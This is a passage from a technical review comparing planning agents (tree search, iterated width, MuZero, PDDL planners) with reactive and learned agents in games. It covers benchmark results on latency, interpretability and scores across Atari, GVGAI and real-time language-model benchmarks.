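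Krarup and colleagues say that their method explains the plan, not the process that found it. The planner may not have evaluated the alternative until someone asked about it, so a contrastive explanation is also an after-the-fact explanation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have also applied the approach to machine-learning models. With an Atari emulator, for example, anyone can force a different move on a deep Q-network, let it play on and compare the scores. A planner has the advantage of searching for the best continuation it can find after the person's move, whereas the network continues in its usual way, which may be a poor test of that move.

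### Monte Carlo tree search

Few video games come with rules that a program can translate into PDDL. Atari games have no such rules and no stated goal, so an agent has to plan with the emulator alone.

Monte Carlo tree search, the most widely used method of this kind, builds a tree with the current state as its root and possible actions as its branches. The version that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* repeats four steps until its time runs out.

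1. Selection: starting at the root, it moves down the tree, choosing at each state the action with the highest selection score (below).
2. Expansion: on reaching an action it has not tried in that state, it adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation: from the new state it plays on, usually with random moves, until the game ends or it reaches a fixed depth.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the total reward to the running average of every action on the path it took.

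The selection score of an action *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average total reward that followed the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and the constant *C* sets how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 visits the program has tried "left" 60 times with an average of 0.5 and "right" 10 times with an average of 0.4. With *C* = √2, left scores 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89 and right scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the program tries right next. As the program tries right more often, the bonus for right shrinks and further tries depend more on its average. When the search ends, the agent plays the action with the highest average at the root, observes the new state and searches again.

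Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of their version of tree search choosing a wrong action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The proof doesn't guarantee a good choice with the number of simulations an agent has time to run. Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, compared planning methods on 54 Atari games with a budget of 150,000 simulated frames per decision, about 42 minutes of play. Tree search used this budget to run 500 simulations of 300 frames each. It never scored in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road. The chicken has to move up at least 240 times to earn a point, and random moves almost never take it that far. Every simulation returned zero, so all actions had the same average score.

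This search leaves a record that people can partly read. Every state in the tree is a real state of the game, so a person can display it on the screen, see which lines of play the program examined and count how often it followed each one. The numbers used to choose the move are harder to interpret. An average of 0.7 for one move and 0.6 for another shows that simulated play went better after the first, but not why. The full record of one Atari decision runs to tens of thousands of frames, and only experiments with readers can show how much of it people can use.

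### Keeping only what is new

Iterated width, the method that Lipovetzky and colleagues tested against tree search, explores systematically instead of at random. It describes each state by a set of atoms, which are simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the player is in cell (1, 2)". The simplest version is called IW(1).

1. Start with the current state and mark its atoms as seen.
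2. Take the oldest state that the search has kept but not yet expanded, and use the simulator to generate the result of every action.
3. Keep a new state only if it makes true at least one atom not seen before, and mark its atoms as seen. Discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the time is up, then play the first action on the path with the highest total reward.

IW(2) applies the same test to pairs of atoms, so it keeps a state in which two previously seen atoms appear together for the first time. IW(3) uses triples, and so on.

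The earlier Sokoban level has 24 atoms: 12 for the cells the player can be in, 11 for the cells the box can be in, and one for the box being gone. IW(1) keeps a state only if the state makes at least one atom true for the first time, so it keeps at most 24 states, whereas an exhaustive search may have to consider all 121 positions. If IW(1) tries left, right, up and down in that order, the winning position is the 13th state it keeps.

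This saving can make IW(1) miss a solution, as happens if the hole in that level is one row lower. The box then needs pushes in two directions. In the shortest solution, the player pushes it down, walks round to its left and pushes it right twice. After the push down, the player's next step left leads to a cell that the search has already reached on another path, and the box has not moved. The state contains no new atom, so IW(1) discards it and, with the same order of moves, finds no solution. IW(2) keeps the state because its combination of player cell and box cell is new.

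Geffner and Geffner (2015), in *Width-Based Planning for General Video-Game Playing*, found this weakness in GVGAI's puzzle games. On a set of ten, extra time did not help IW(1), which won 45 of 250 plays with 40 milliseconds per move and 44 with a full second. With the same increase in time, IW(2) went from 46 wins to 81. IW(2) is impractical on Atari because of the number of states it could generate. Lipovetzky and colleagues defined each atom as one value of one of the console's 128 bytes of memory, and each byte can take 256 values. With 18 actions, IW(1) generates at most about 590,000 states, but IW(2) could generate 19 billion.

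Unlike random simulation, IW(1) often searches far ahead. In the Atari games, its paths usually reached 6 to 22 seconds into the future, while breadth-first search with the same budget reached 0.3 seconds. IW(1) scored in Freeway and did better than tree search in 31 of the 54 games.

After the search, a person can read a path, which lists actions with the states and rewards along it. The path only partly explains the move, because the agent plays the first action and then searches again, so it may never follow the rest. In a game with chance, the path also records only one possible outcome. Geffner and Geffner give the example of a monster that moves at random to the player's right. If the simulator moves the monster further right, a step to the right will appear safe. They reduced this danger for the next step only, by sampling every immediate action ten times and ruling out those that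 killed the player most often.

The atoms also have to mean something to the reader. In GVGAI, Geffner and Geffner used statements about which type of object is in which cell, so a person can see what was new about each state the search kept. In Atari the new thing might be that the 57th byte of memory has taken the value 112, which few players would recognise as a reason to explore further. Later versions replaced memory, which human players cannot see, with screen images. *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations* (2020) trained a network to turn each image into true-or-false symbols without human labels, so a symbol may not correspond to anything a person has a word for. In *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019), a trained policy network chooses which actions the search tries. Such an agent still looks ahead in a real simulator, but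 explaining why it examined one line and ignored another requires explaining the network's choices.

### Search in a learned model

MuZero goes further and learns the forward model itself. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected functions, all of them neural networks:

- *s*<sup>0</sup> = *h*(*o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>) turns the observations so far into a hidden state, an array of numbers.
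- *r*<sup>k</sup>, *s*<sup>k</sup> = *g*(*s*<sup>k−1</sup>, *a*<sup>k</sup>) takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- **p**<sup>k</sup>, *v*<sup>k</sup> = *f*(*s*<sup>k</sup>) takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of all the reward still to come.

MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these hidden states. The probabilities **p** steer the search towards promising actions. When the search reaches a new state, it uses the estimate *v* in place of a random simulation. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such combined systems, therefore calls this step "evaluation". The agent then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to how often the search chose that action at the root. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

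A small calculation shows what the search value of a move consists of. Suppose one line of three imagined actions has predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and ends in a state with an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.99, the line is worth

0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> × 0 + 0.99<sup>3</sup> × 5 = 5.84.

The value estimate at the end supplies 4.85 of this total, or 83 percent. A person can see that the agent expected a point on the second move, but the agent prefers the line mostly because of that estimate, which is the same kind of number a deep Q-network outputs. With 50 simulations and 18 actions, the search cannot cover all 324 possible two-move sequences, so it relies on such estimates early.

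The states along the line are harder to read than those in a search with a real simulator. Training requires the hidden states only to predict rewards, values and good actions, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that a hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Researchers need extra tools to display one as a game screen, and they have to take measurements inside the network to find out what it contains. A researcher with an emulator can play the same three actions in the real game and look at the result, but the agent chose its move using its own prediction of that result, which may have been wrong.

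The search does leave a record of the imagined actions, the number of visits to each branch, and the predicted rewards and values, which is more than a deep Q-network leaves. It is less certain that the search changed the move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the number of simulations for the trained agent, its Atari performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. It still performed well with one simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy network. They suggest that by the end of training the network has absorbed the benefits of search. So in Atari the search tree may often accompany a move that the network would have made without it. In Go the agent gained much more from extra search, so the tree there is more likely to be part of the reason for the move.

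A planning agent can be a black box. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, describe such an agent from outside. They argue that a list of keystrokes is too fine-grained to convey what an agent can do, and that it shows the agent's available moves, while a person needs to know what the agent can achieve with them. Their program sets the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through and translates them into terms that a person supplies, such as "next to" or "alive". It then tests whether the agent can get from one chosen state to another, to find out which conditions each ability requires. One result, from a game modelled on Zelda, was that the player can defeat the monster if the monster is alive and next to the player.

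This is a precondition and an effect, the same form as a PDDL action, but it comes from observing the agent, not from its internal workings. The method works whether the agent plans or reacts. It needs a simulator and a vocabulary that suits the game. The published version also needs a game without chance or hidden information.

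## Experiments that vary how fast the game world changes

In Sokoban nothing moves until the player does, so a planner that needs 79 seconds is at no disadvantage. In most video games the world keeps changing while an agent computes its next action. Several groups have measured how this affects performance by running the same game at different speeds, or with more or less outside interference, while keeping everything else the same. None of them asked people to read a plan or an explanation. Their results still matter to the criticism that trained networks are opaque, because a readable planning agent can replace an opaque one only in games where it can plan fast enough to play well.

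### Rooms, doors and buttons

In *Planning and Reactive Agents in Dynamic Game Environments* (2013), Barták, Brom and colleagues built a maze game in the Unreal Development Kit, a 3D game engine. Each level is a grid of rooms joined by corridors, with a door in the middle of every corridor and a button at each end. A button may open some doors and close others anywhere on the map. All doors start closed. The agent knows what every button does and has to reach a goal room. Moving to the next room takes about a second, and pushing a button takes about 0.2 seconds.

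Even a map of six rooms can be hard to solve. In the example from Barták and colleagues, the shortest solution takes nine moves and four button pushes, or about ten seconds, and the agent has to walk away from the goal twice. One button looks helpful because it lets the agent into the room next to the goal, but it traps the agent there.

While the agent plays, the program changes doors at random. Three settings control this interference:

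- Delay is the average time between changes: 0.5, 1.5 or 3 seconds.
- Impact is the share of all doors that one change affects: 5, 10 or 20 percent.
- Friendliness is the probability that an affected door ends up open: 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

The average time between changes to any single door is the delay divided by the impact. It ranges from 2.5 seconds in the busiest setting to a minute in the calmest. Barták and colleagues based this range on rough estimates for real games. For example, they expected small, hostile changes every 0.5 to 2 seconds in a shootout, and changes more than 5 seconds apart in a role-playing quest without combat.

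The planning agents translate the current state into PDDL, send it to a classical planner and stand still until they receive a plan. While carrying out the plan, they continuously check that it is still valid and call the planner again if it is not. Barták and colleagues tested the planners Fast Forward, BlackBox, SGPlan 6 and Probe. They dropped a fifth, LAMA 2011, although it had won the latest international planning competition. LAMA spent between several hundred milliseconds and several seconds on translation before it started to plan, and in trial runs it did worse than an agent that pushed buttons at random.

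The reactive agents follow short hand-written rules. The Greedy agent moves whenever it can reach a place closer to the goal. It pushes a button only if the button is in its room and would open a closed door without closing an open one. The Random agent picks a reachable button at random, walks to it and pushes it. The Inactive agent does nothing until there is an open path to the goal. Every agent, including those with planners, takes an open path to the goal as soon as one exists.

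The experiment used 31 maps, 45 combinations of settings, seven agents and three repetitions, for a total of 29,295 runs and more than 50 days of computing. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent reached the goal before time ran out.

| Map | Best planner | Greedy | Random | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 rooms | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 7×7 rooms | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
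| 10×10 rooms | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 13×13 rooms | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| All runs | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Overall, the best planners and Greedy were statistically indistinguishable, but this result depends on the settings Barták and colleagues chose. They included more hostile worlds than friendly ones because the reactive agents clearly dominated at a friendliness of 0.3 and above. A friendlier selection would have put Greedy ahead.

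The results for each setting are more informative than the average. As changes became more frequent, SGPlan succeeded less often and Greedy more often. A random change that opens a door helps an agent standing in front of it, but one that closes a door can ruin a plan. When friendliness was 0, interference only closed doors, so waiting was useless and the planners won. They also won when changes came three seconds apart.

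Planning agents spent 25 to 33 percent of their solution time deliberating, compared with less than 0.2 percent for the reactive agents. Planning gets harder as maps grow, because the planner has at most 160 specific actions to consider on a 5×5 map but up to 1,248 on a 13×13 map. Barták and colleagues put the limit for planning in under a second somewhere above 100 facts and 200 actions, roughly the size of their 7×7 maps. Plans for larger maps also depend on more doors staying as they were when planning started.

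Some features of the experiment favoured Greedy. Barták and colleagues concede that standing in front of a door until it happens to open is a poor strategy in most games, but here even Inactive reached the goal in 31 percent of runs. The time limit also affects the comparison between map sizes. On the three smaller sizes, Greedy often arrived shortly before time ran out and would probably have succeeded more often with longer limits, whereas most runs on the 13×13 maps ended well within the limit. The planners' successful runs were faster than Greedy's (23 to 28 seconds on average on the smallest maps, against 32), but these averages leave out every failed run.

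*To Plan or to Simply React?* (Černý, Barták and colleagues, 2015), a longer follow-up, tested five classical planners and also concluded that planning agents do better if the problem is small, or if changes are hostile or infrequent. It added a planner for simplified problems in which actions can make facts true but never false, as if buttons could open doors but not close them. Such problems are easier to solve, but this planner did worse than the classical ones because the simplified descriptions led to poorer plans. *Comparing reactive techniques to classical planning for intelligent virtual agents* (2012), Černý's master's thesis behind the first paper, makes the stricter claim that planners win *only* in these cases.

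### A reactive agent that anyone can read

Greedy's entire policy can be stated in one sentence. The experiment included no trained network, so its results reflect the effect of looking ahead, not a difference in how readable the agents' policies are. Most comparisons of planners with trained networks change both lookahead and readability.

Greedy won in the fast, friendly mazes with a very simple rule, so an agent can react quickly without an opaque policy. If the reactive agent there had been a deep Q-network, its success might have suggested that choosing an explainable agent means accepting a weaker player. On the small maps, the planners won and also produced plans that a person could check.

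Greedy's rule fully explains its moves but gives little insight into the maze. If the agent stands still for ten seconds, the reason is that it cannot get closer to the goal and no harmless button is within reach. The rule does not cover whether the door will open, or whether a button three rooms away would open it. A planner's route shows both, assuming that no door changes by chance. In the busiest setting that assumption fails within seconds, so the log would contain mostly plans that the agent abandoned.

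### Slow reasoning under a live clock

Recent experiments replace the planner with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model isn't strictly a planning agent, since it may have no forward model. Its written reasoning also may not accurately explain its choice. It still needs time to deliberate, far more than the planners in the maze.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks spread evenly over six types of game. It gives a model a text description of the game and a choice of legal actions. Under the live clock, the game keeps running while the model computes, and the last action stays in effect. Under the paused clock, the game stops until the model answers. The tasks, instructions and rules are the same under both clocks.

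Pan and colleagues separate a model's response latency from the age of its action. If the model observes the game at time *t<sup>o</sup>*, answers at *t<sup>r</sup>* and the game applies the action at *t<sup>a</sup>*, then

latency = *t<sup>r</sup>* − *t<sup>o</sup>* and action age = *t<sup>a</sup>* − *t<sup>o</sup>*.

The action age is at least as long as the time the model takes to answer, because an answer may have to wait for the game's next step. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it had gone one cell further down by the time it turned, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy.

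The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that averaged 19 seconds per response under the live clock, and Jev, a "decision model" that scores the listed choices and answered in about half a second. Game scores measure progress as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
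| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol was the better player in five of the six games when the game paused for its responses, and the worse player in all six when the game kept running. In Snake, its median response took 14 seconds, during which the snake moves 21 cells, and its live score was equivalent to about one piece of food in ten games.

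The two models differ in much more than speed, and both are opaque, so this comparison separates the effect of deliberation from other causes less clearly than the door experiment does. Changes within a single model are better evidence. Jev's average score fell from 28.3 with the clock paused to 13.5 live, and to 10.9 and 6.6 when Pan and colleagues ran the games at 1.5 times and twice the normal speed. Answering quickly did not guarantee a high score. Ten decision models answered in under a second on average, and their live scores ranged from 1.7 to 16.6. The fastest, at a quarter of a second, scored 7.4.

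*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a multiplayer shooting game and, unlike RealtimeBench, compares them with a readable agent. The game either waits for every model to answer or advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and a character whose model has not answered yet does nothing. For the readable agent, Wang and colleagues wrote a finite-state machine, a simple bot that switches between a few behaviours according to fixed rules and answers in a fraction of a millisecond. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on the two levels where agents do not fight one another.

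| Level and agent | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cooperating characters, Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Four cooperating characters, rule-based bot | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One character, Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| One character, rule-based bot | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At Gemini's median latency of 3.2 seconds, about 80 of the shortest steps pass before each answer. Gemini's shooting accuracy across the levels fell from 0.82 to 0.23 because targets had moved by the time it fired. Results from the levels in which models fight one another are harder to interpret, since a weak model can do better because its opponents have slowed down.

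More deliberation helped a slow model mainly when the game waited for its decisions. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a memory and several reasoning steps per decision, which raised its median response time to 5.9 seconds. On the cooperative level, these additions improved play when the game waited, made almost no difference at the 250-millisecond setting and lowered the score at the 40-millisecond setting. Qwen-3.5 9B, a weaker but much faster model, still responded in about 0.2 seconds with the same additions, which raised its score from 0 to 0.05 at the 250-millisecond setting.

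How much a delay lowers performance depends on the game, as it did in the maze. Wang and colleagues ran Gemini under the same clocks in a cooking game and a building game. When the games advanced in 40-millisecond steps instead of waiting for Gemini, its success rate stayed at 0.55 in the cooking game and fell from 0.45 to 0.40 in the building game. In the shooter, it fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

### Fewer actions or outdated ones

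A slow agent can lose because its actions come too late or because it takes too few of them. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in games they wrote for the purpose. Their program pauses the game while a model computes, then runs the game for as long as the computation took before applying the model's action. The delay does not include time lost to a slow internet connection.

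In SoloCraft, where the player collects, prepares and delivers items before a deadline, slowness lowered scores mainly by reducing the number of actions. GPT-5.5 made 43 actions per game when thinking took no game time and 8 when it did, and its score fell from 0.252 to 0.052. Its score per action hardly changed (0.0059 and 0.0065), so its decisions were about as good. Outdated actions mattered more in MonsterShoot, where targets move. All four models that Lin and colleagues tested did worse in that game when thinking took game time, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.464 to 0.056.

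In LastStand, the player stands on a platform whose tiles turn red and then fall away. Two models survived longer with the delay. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.147 to 0.248 and GPT-5.4's from 0.148 to 0.253. The best strategy is to stand still on a safe tile, and Lin and colleagues suggest that a slower agent makes fewer fatal steps. Each model played only five games and scores varied widely, so the gains could be partly luck, but their explanation fits Inactive's unexpected successes in the maze.

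The delay mattered less when both players were slow. In a competitive delivery game, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten matches when thinking time did not count. With the delay, GPT-5.5 won five, lost three and drew two, although it took about 16 seconds per decision and the other models took 4 to 7.

### A learned switch between reacting and planning

If planning pays in some situations and not in others, an agent could choose each time. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a small controller to make that choice. It can take one action from a reactive network or ask a planner for a short, medium or long sequence of actions and carry out the whole sequence. Every action costs one unit of time, and a plan of *k* actions also costs computing time in proportion to its length:

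reward for a plan = −α*k* − *k*, reward for a reactive action = −1.

With the usual setting, α = 0.5, a plan of ten actions counts as 15 units, so planning is worthwhile only if the network would need more than 15 actions to get as far.

The controller has to judge this before any planning takes place. Its main clue is an uncertainty score from the reactive policy, which consists of four networks trained to imitate the planner. For a choice among separate moves, the program averages the four networks' probabilities for each move *j* and calculates

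*u*(*s*) = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*(*j*) log *P*(*j*).

If all four networks give the same move a probability of 1, *u* is 0. If two give left a probability of 1 and two give down a probability of 1, the average probability is one half for each move and *u* is 0.69. The controller also receives the distance to the goal, its previous choice, and the same information from the previous three decisions.

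Labiosa and Hanna tested this on five tasks, including Sokoban with three boxes on a 6×6 grid. The reactive networks had trained on only half of the levels. In Sokoban, the controller used the network for 44 percent of its decisions and the longest plans for the rest. It took 24.3 units of time on average, compared with 133.0 for always using the network and 44.7 for the best fixed strategy, always making medium plans. Without the uncertainty score, the controller averaged 73.9. It also beat every fixed strategy on the other four tasks, though in a level with a key and a locked door, always making medium plans came close (27.2, against 25.1 for the controller).

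The effects of an unpredictable world resembled those in the maze. When Labiosa and Hanna added small random disturbances to the agent's actions, the reactive network's share of decisions rose from about 45 to 70 percent, and the share of long plans fell from about 20 to 5 percent. However, their planner had a perfect forward model, and nothing in the world moved while it computed, so delay used up the controller's time but never removed an option.

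The switch shows a reader which actions came from a plan and which from a network, and gives an uncertainty score for each decision. The controller is itself a trained network, so the score only partly explains its choice. The plans can also disappear from the record. On three of the tasks, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the reactive networks on the planner's moves during play. As the networks improved, the controller called the planner less and less, until it used only the networks. The agent was then purely reactive, like the one with the precomputed Sokoban table.

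### A slow model that advises a fast one

Another design runs both kinds of computation at once. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) pairs a fast model that chooses a joystick action 15 times a second with a reasoning model that advises it and takes about 1.5 seconds per response. The fast model uses the latest advice until new advice arrives, so it never waits and takes about 15 actions per message.

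Li and Shi compared two ways of passing the slow model's advice to the fast model. In the first, the fast model receives the slow model's text. In the second, a small trained network converts the slow model's internal activity into eight lists of 4,096 numbers, which the fast model receives instead of text. Each entry below is an average over 12 short games.

| Atari game | Fast model alone | With text advice | With numerical advice |
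|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |

Numerical advice did significantly better than text in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and the two did not differ significantly in the other five games. Both kinds helped only in games where deliberation was useful. Across the seven Atari games and a driving simulator, the gains from numerical advice and from text had a correlation of 0.93, partly because Li and Shi trained the numerical channel to reproduce the actions that the fast model chose after reading the text. The zero score in Road Runner also exaggerates the benefit. When they retrained the fast model's output layer to handle added text, it scored well without advice and all three versions tied.

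People can read the text advice, which in Road Runner amounted to "head right", but not the numerical messages. Li and Shi looked for the closest words to these messages in the fast model's vocabulary of about 150,000 entries and found rare characters and fragments of code, no closer than chance. The lists of closest words changed by only 3 to 8 percent from one message to the next within a game, so they mostly reflected which game was being played and revealed little about the current situation. In the two games where scores clearly differed between the channels, the numerical channel led to higher scores.

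Even readable advice is weak evidence of why the fast model chose an action. Before the retraining, adding the text changed the model's preferred action for 70 to 90 percent of messages in every game, including games in which its score then collapsed. Li and Shi attribute this to the unfamiliar input. An observer who sees the advice and then a new action could easily assume the model followed the advice, but the presence of extra text alone may have changed its choice.

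Giving the fast model old advice along with the latest lowered its scores, especially in the faster game. When it received the last three messages instead of only the latest, it scored zero in every game of Road Runner, where obstacles arrive moment by moment. In Ms. Pac-Man, where pellets disappear more slowly, its scores fell only mildly.

### Lessons written between games

The slow model can also do all its work before play. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev in a procedure they call TORSI. One round for one type of game has four steps.

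1. Jev plays ten practice tasks live, and the program records what it saw, what it chose, how late each action was and what happened.
2. The teacher studies the failures. It returns to saved positions in a paused or slowed game and tries other actions to see where they lead.
3. The teacher drafts written lessons, Jev tries them at live speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten further tasks with the new lessons. The program adopts them only if the average score is higher than with the old ones.

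Jev makes every choice itself during scored games. After two rounds, its average score on ten unseen tasks per game rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Practice helped most when it combined the teacher's experiments with Jev's trial runs. After one round, the average was 13.08 with only lessons that the teacher wrote from recorded failures, 14.14 with only the teacher's experiments, 13.07 with only Jev's trial runs, and 19.35 with both experiments and trial runs. Pan and colleagues gave some variants more practice than others, which may explain part of the difference.

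The lessons are in plain English. One Snake lesson is to check the next turn as well as the immediate move, and to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. One Tetris lesson is that, on boards lower than 17 rows, the player should prefer to clear a line only if this also lowers the highest column and buries at most one more cell. A person can check such rules against the game and correct or delete them, which isn't possible with the weights of a deep Q-network. Other models could use the lessons unchanged. With the lessons written for Jev, the average of StartLux 4B, a small decision model, rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but a larger version's Tetris result fell from 33.12 to 24.08.

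A person can read the instructions here, but the process that applies them remains opaque. Pan and colleagues measured the lessons' effect on scores and did not test whether any particular move followed from a lesson. *AutoPILOT*, described earlier, goes further because its slow model writes the fast controller itself as a program, so the text that a person reads is also the rule that chooses the action.

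TORSI narrows the gap to slow reasoning but doesn't close it. Jev scored 24.19 under the live clock, well below the 43.9 that GPT-6.1-sol averaged when the games waited for it. The models also received exact text descriptions of each game, so they avoided the delay and mistakes of reading a screen. The teacher needs a game that it can save, pause and restart, as tree search does on Atari, although the teacher uses this ability only between games.

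## Scores on shared game benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare planners with trained networks by their scores on shared sets of games. A score measures how well an agent played under particular conditions. The researchers who produced the scores below did not test whether a person could follow the agents' decisions, so the scores don't measure interpretability. They do indicate how much playing strength might be lost or gained by replacing an opaque agent with a readable one.

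The conditions vary so much that a score means little without them.

| Agent | Forward model | Training on the game | Time per move | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI planners | Supplied | None | 40 milliseconds | Positions of objects, with their types anonymised |
| GVGAI networks (2018) | None | One million frames | One pass through the network | Screen image |
| Atari, iterated width (2015) | The emulator | None | Up to 89 seconds on average | Console memory |
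| Atari, deep Q-network | None | Up to 200 million frames | About 0.0001 seconds | Last four frames |
| Atari, MuZero (2019) | Learned | 20 billion frames | 50 simulations | Screen images |
| NetHack, hand-written programs (2021) | None | None, but programmers add their own knowledge | Two hours for 512 games | Map symbols, status and messages |
| NetHack, networks (2021) | None | Up to 500 million steps for the official baseline | Two hours for 512 games | Map symbols, status and messages |
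| ARC-AGI-3, language-model agents (2026) | None, though some agents write one | No separate training phase | The game waits | Grid of colours, usually as text |

An agent's access to the game and the amount of training it has had can each raise its score. A planner with access to the emulator can undo a fatal move. A network trained for millions of frames may have seen almost the same screen many times. An agent that reads the console's memory doesn't have to find the player on the screen.

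### Eight GVGAI games

Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, an improved version of it and an actor-critic network on the first level of eight GVGAI games. They compared the results with an earlier study's scores for planners based on tree search, iterated width and genetic algorithms, which simulate random sequences of actions and then keep and vary the best. The planners used a simulator and needed no training, while the networks trained for hours and had no simulator to plan with. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues described this as "comparing apples and oranges".

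| Game | Genetic algorithm | Tree search | Iterated width | Deep Q-network | Improved Q-network | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80.4 | 72.6 | 80.2 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| Wait For Breakfast | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frogs | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missile Command | 2.6 | −3 | 6.8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Seaquest | 435 | 638.2 | 224.6 | 600 | 800 | 1200 |
| Boulder Dash | 3.4 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
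| Zelda | 3.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Superman | 157 | 6699 | 130.2 | 500 | 0 | 800 |

Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues conclude that planners have a slight advantage. The best planner beat the best network in five of the eight games and lost in two, but which planner was best varied by game. A single network, the actor-critic, outscored tree search and the genetic algorithm in five games each, but lost to iterated width in four games and beat it in three. For each type of planner, the paper reports the best-scoring agent in each game, so the scores for one type can come from different programs.

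In Frogs, the player crosses a dangerous road and river and earns a single point for arriving. The genetic algorithm and iterated width always won, while the networks never did. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues explain that the networks received no reward along the way to learn from, whereas a planner only has to look far enough ahead. They say that the Atari game Freeway, by contrast, gives a reward for every lane. But according to Lipovetzky and colleagues, Freeway rewards only a complete crossing, and deep Q-networks learn it well, so the lack of intermediate rewards does not fully explain the networks' failure in Frogs. Another possible cause is that they trained for only a million frames, far fewer than Atari networks usually get.

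In Seaquest, by contrast, the actor-critic network scored almost twice as much as the best planner. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air every 25 turns. The game's frequent rewards favour learning. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues write in their discussion of the training curves that none of the networks seems to chase the divers. When they compare the networks with planners, however, they write that the networks easily learned the game's sequence of tasks. A score of 1200 is compatible with either account.

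Boulder Dash requires quick reactions to falling rocks and a long-term plan for collecting diamonds without getting trapped. Collecting a diamond brings a rock down towards the player, so an agent that collects none survives longer, and both Q-networks had trouble moving beyond that strategy. The actor-critic network, which learned from 12 copies of the game at once, moved beyond it and nearly matched tree search. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm did not look far enough ahead and that iterated width could not handle enemies that move at random.

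In Superman, the player earns nothing for catching a villain and one point for taking him to jail, plus 1000 points for jailing them all. The networks sometimes found a good routine by accident but could not repeat it, because the villains appear at random. Tree search scored 6699, the best network 800, an agent that pressed buttons at random 4, and the improved Q-network 0.

### Games designed to mislead

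In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) used GVGAI to build games whose rewards lead agents away from the best strategy. They trained five actor-critic networks per level for five million frames each and compared them with six planners that could use the simulator and had 40 milliseconds per move. Each agent played each level about 150 times.

| Level | Networks | Best planner | Worst planner |
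|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.12 | 1.0 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 8.75 | −5.15 |

Each game tests a different weakness. In DeceptiCoins, the player must choose between a near path with a few coins and a distant path with more, and cannot switch afterward. The networks found the better path on the smallest level but not on the largest. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing but grows into a flower worth ten points. The networks' scores rose during training as they learned where the flowers were, then fell as they began collecting too quickly for the seeds to grow. Some planners scored higher, but Bontrager and colleagues suspect this was only because they collected more slowly.

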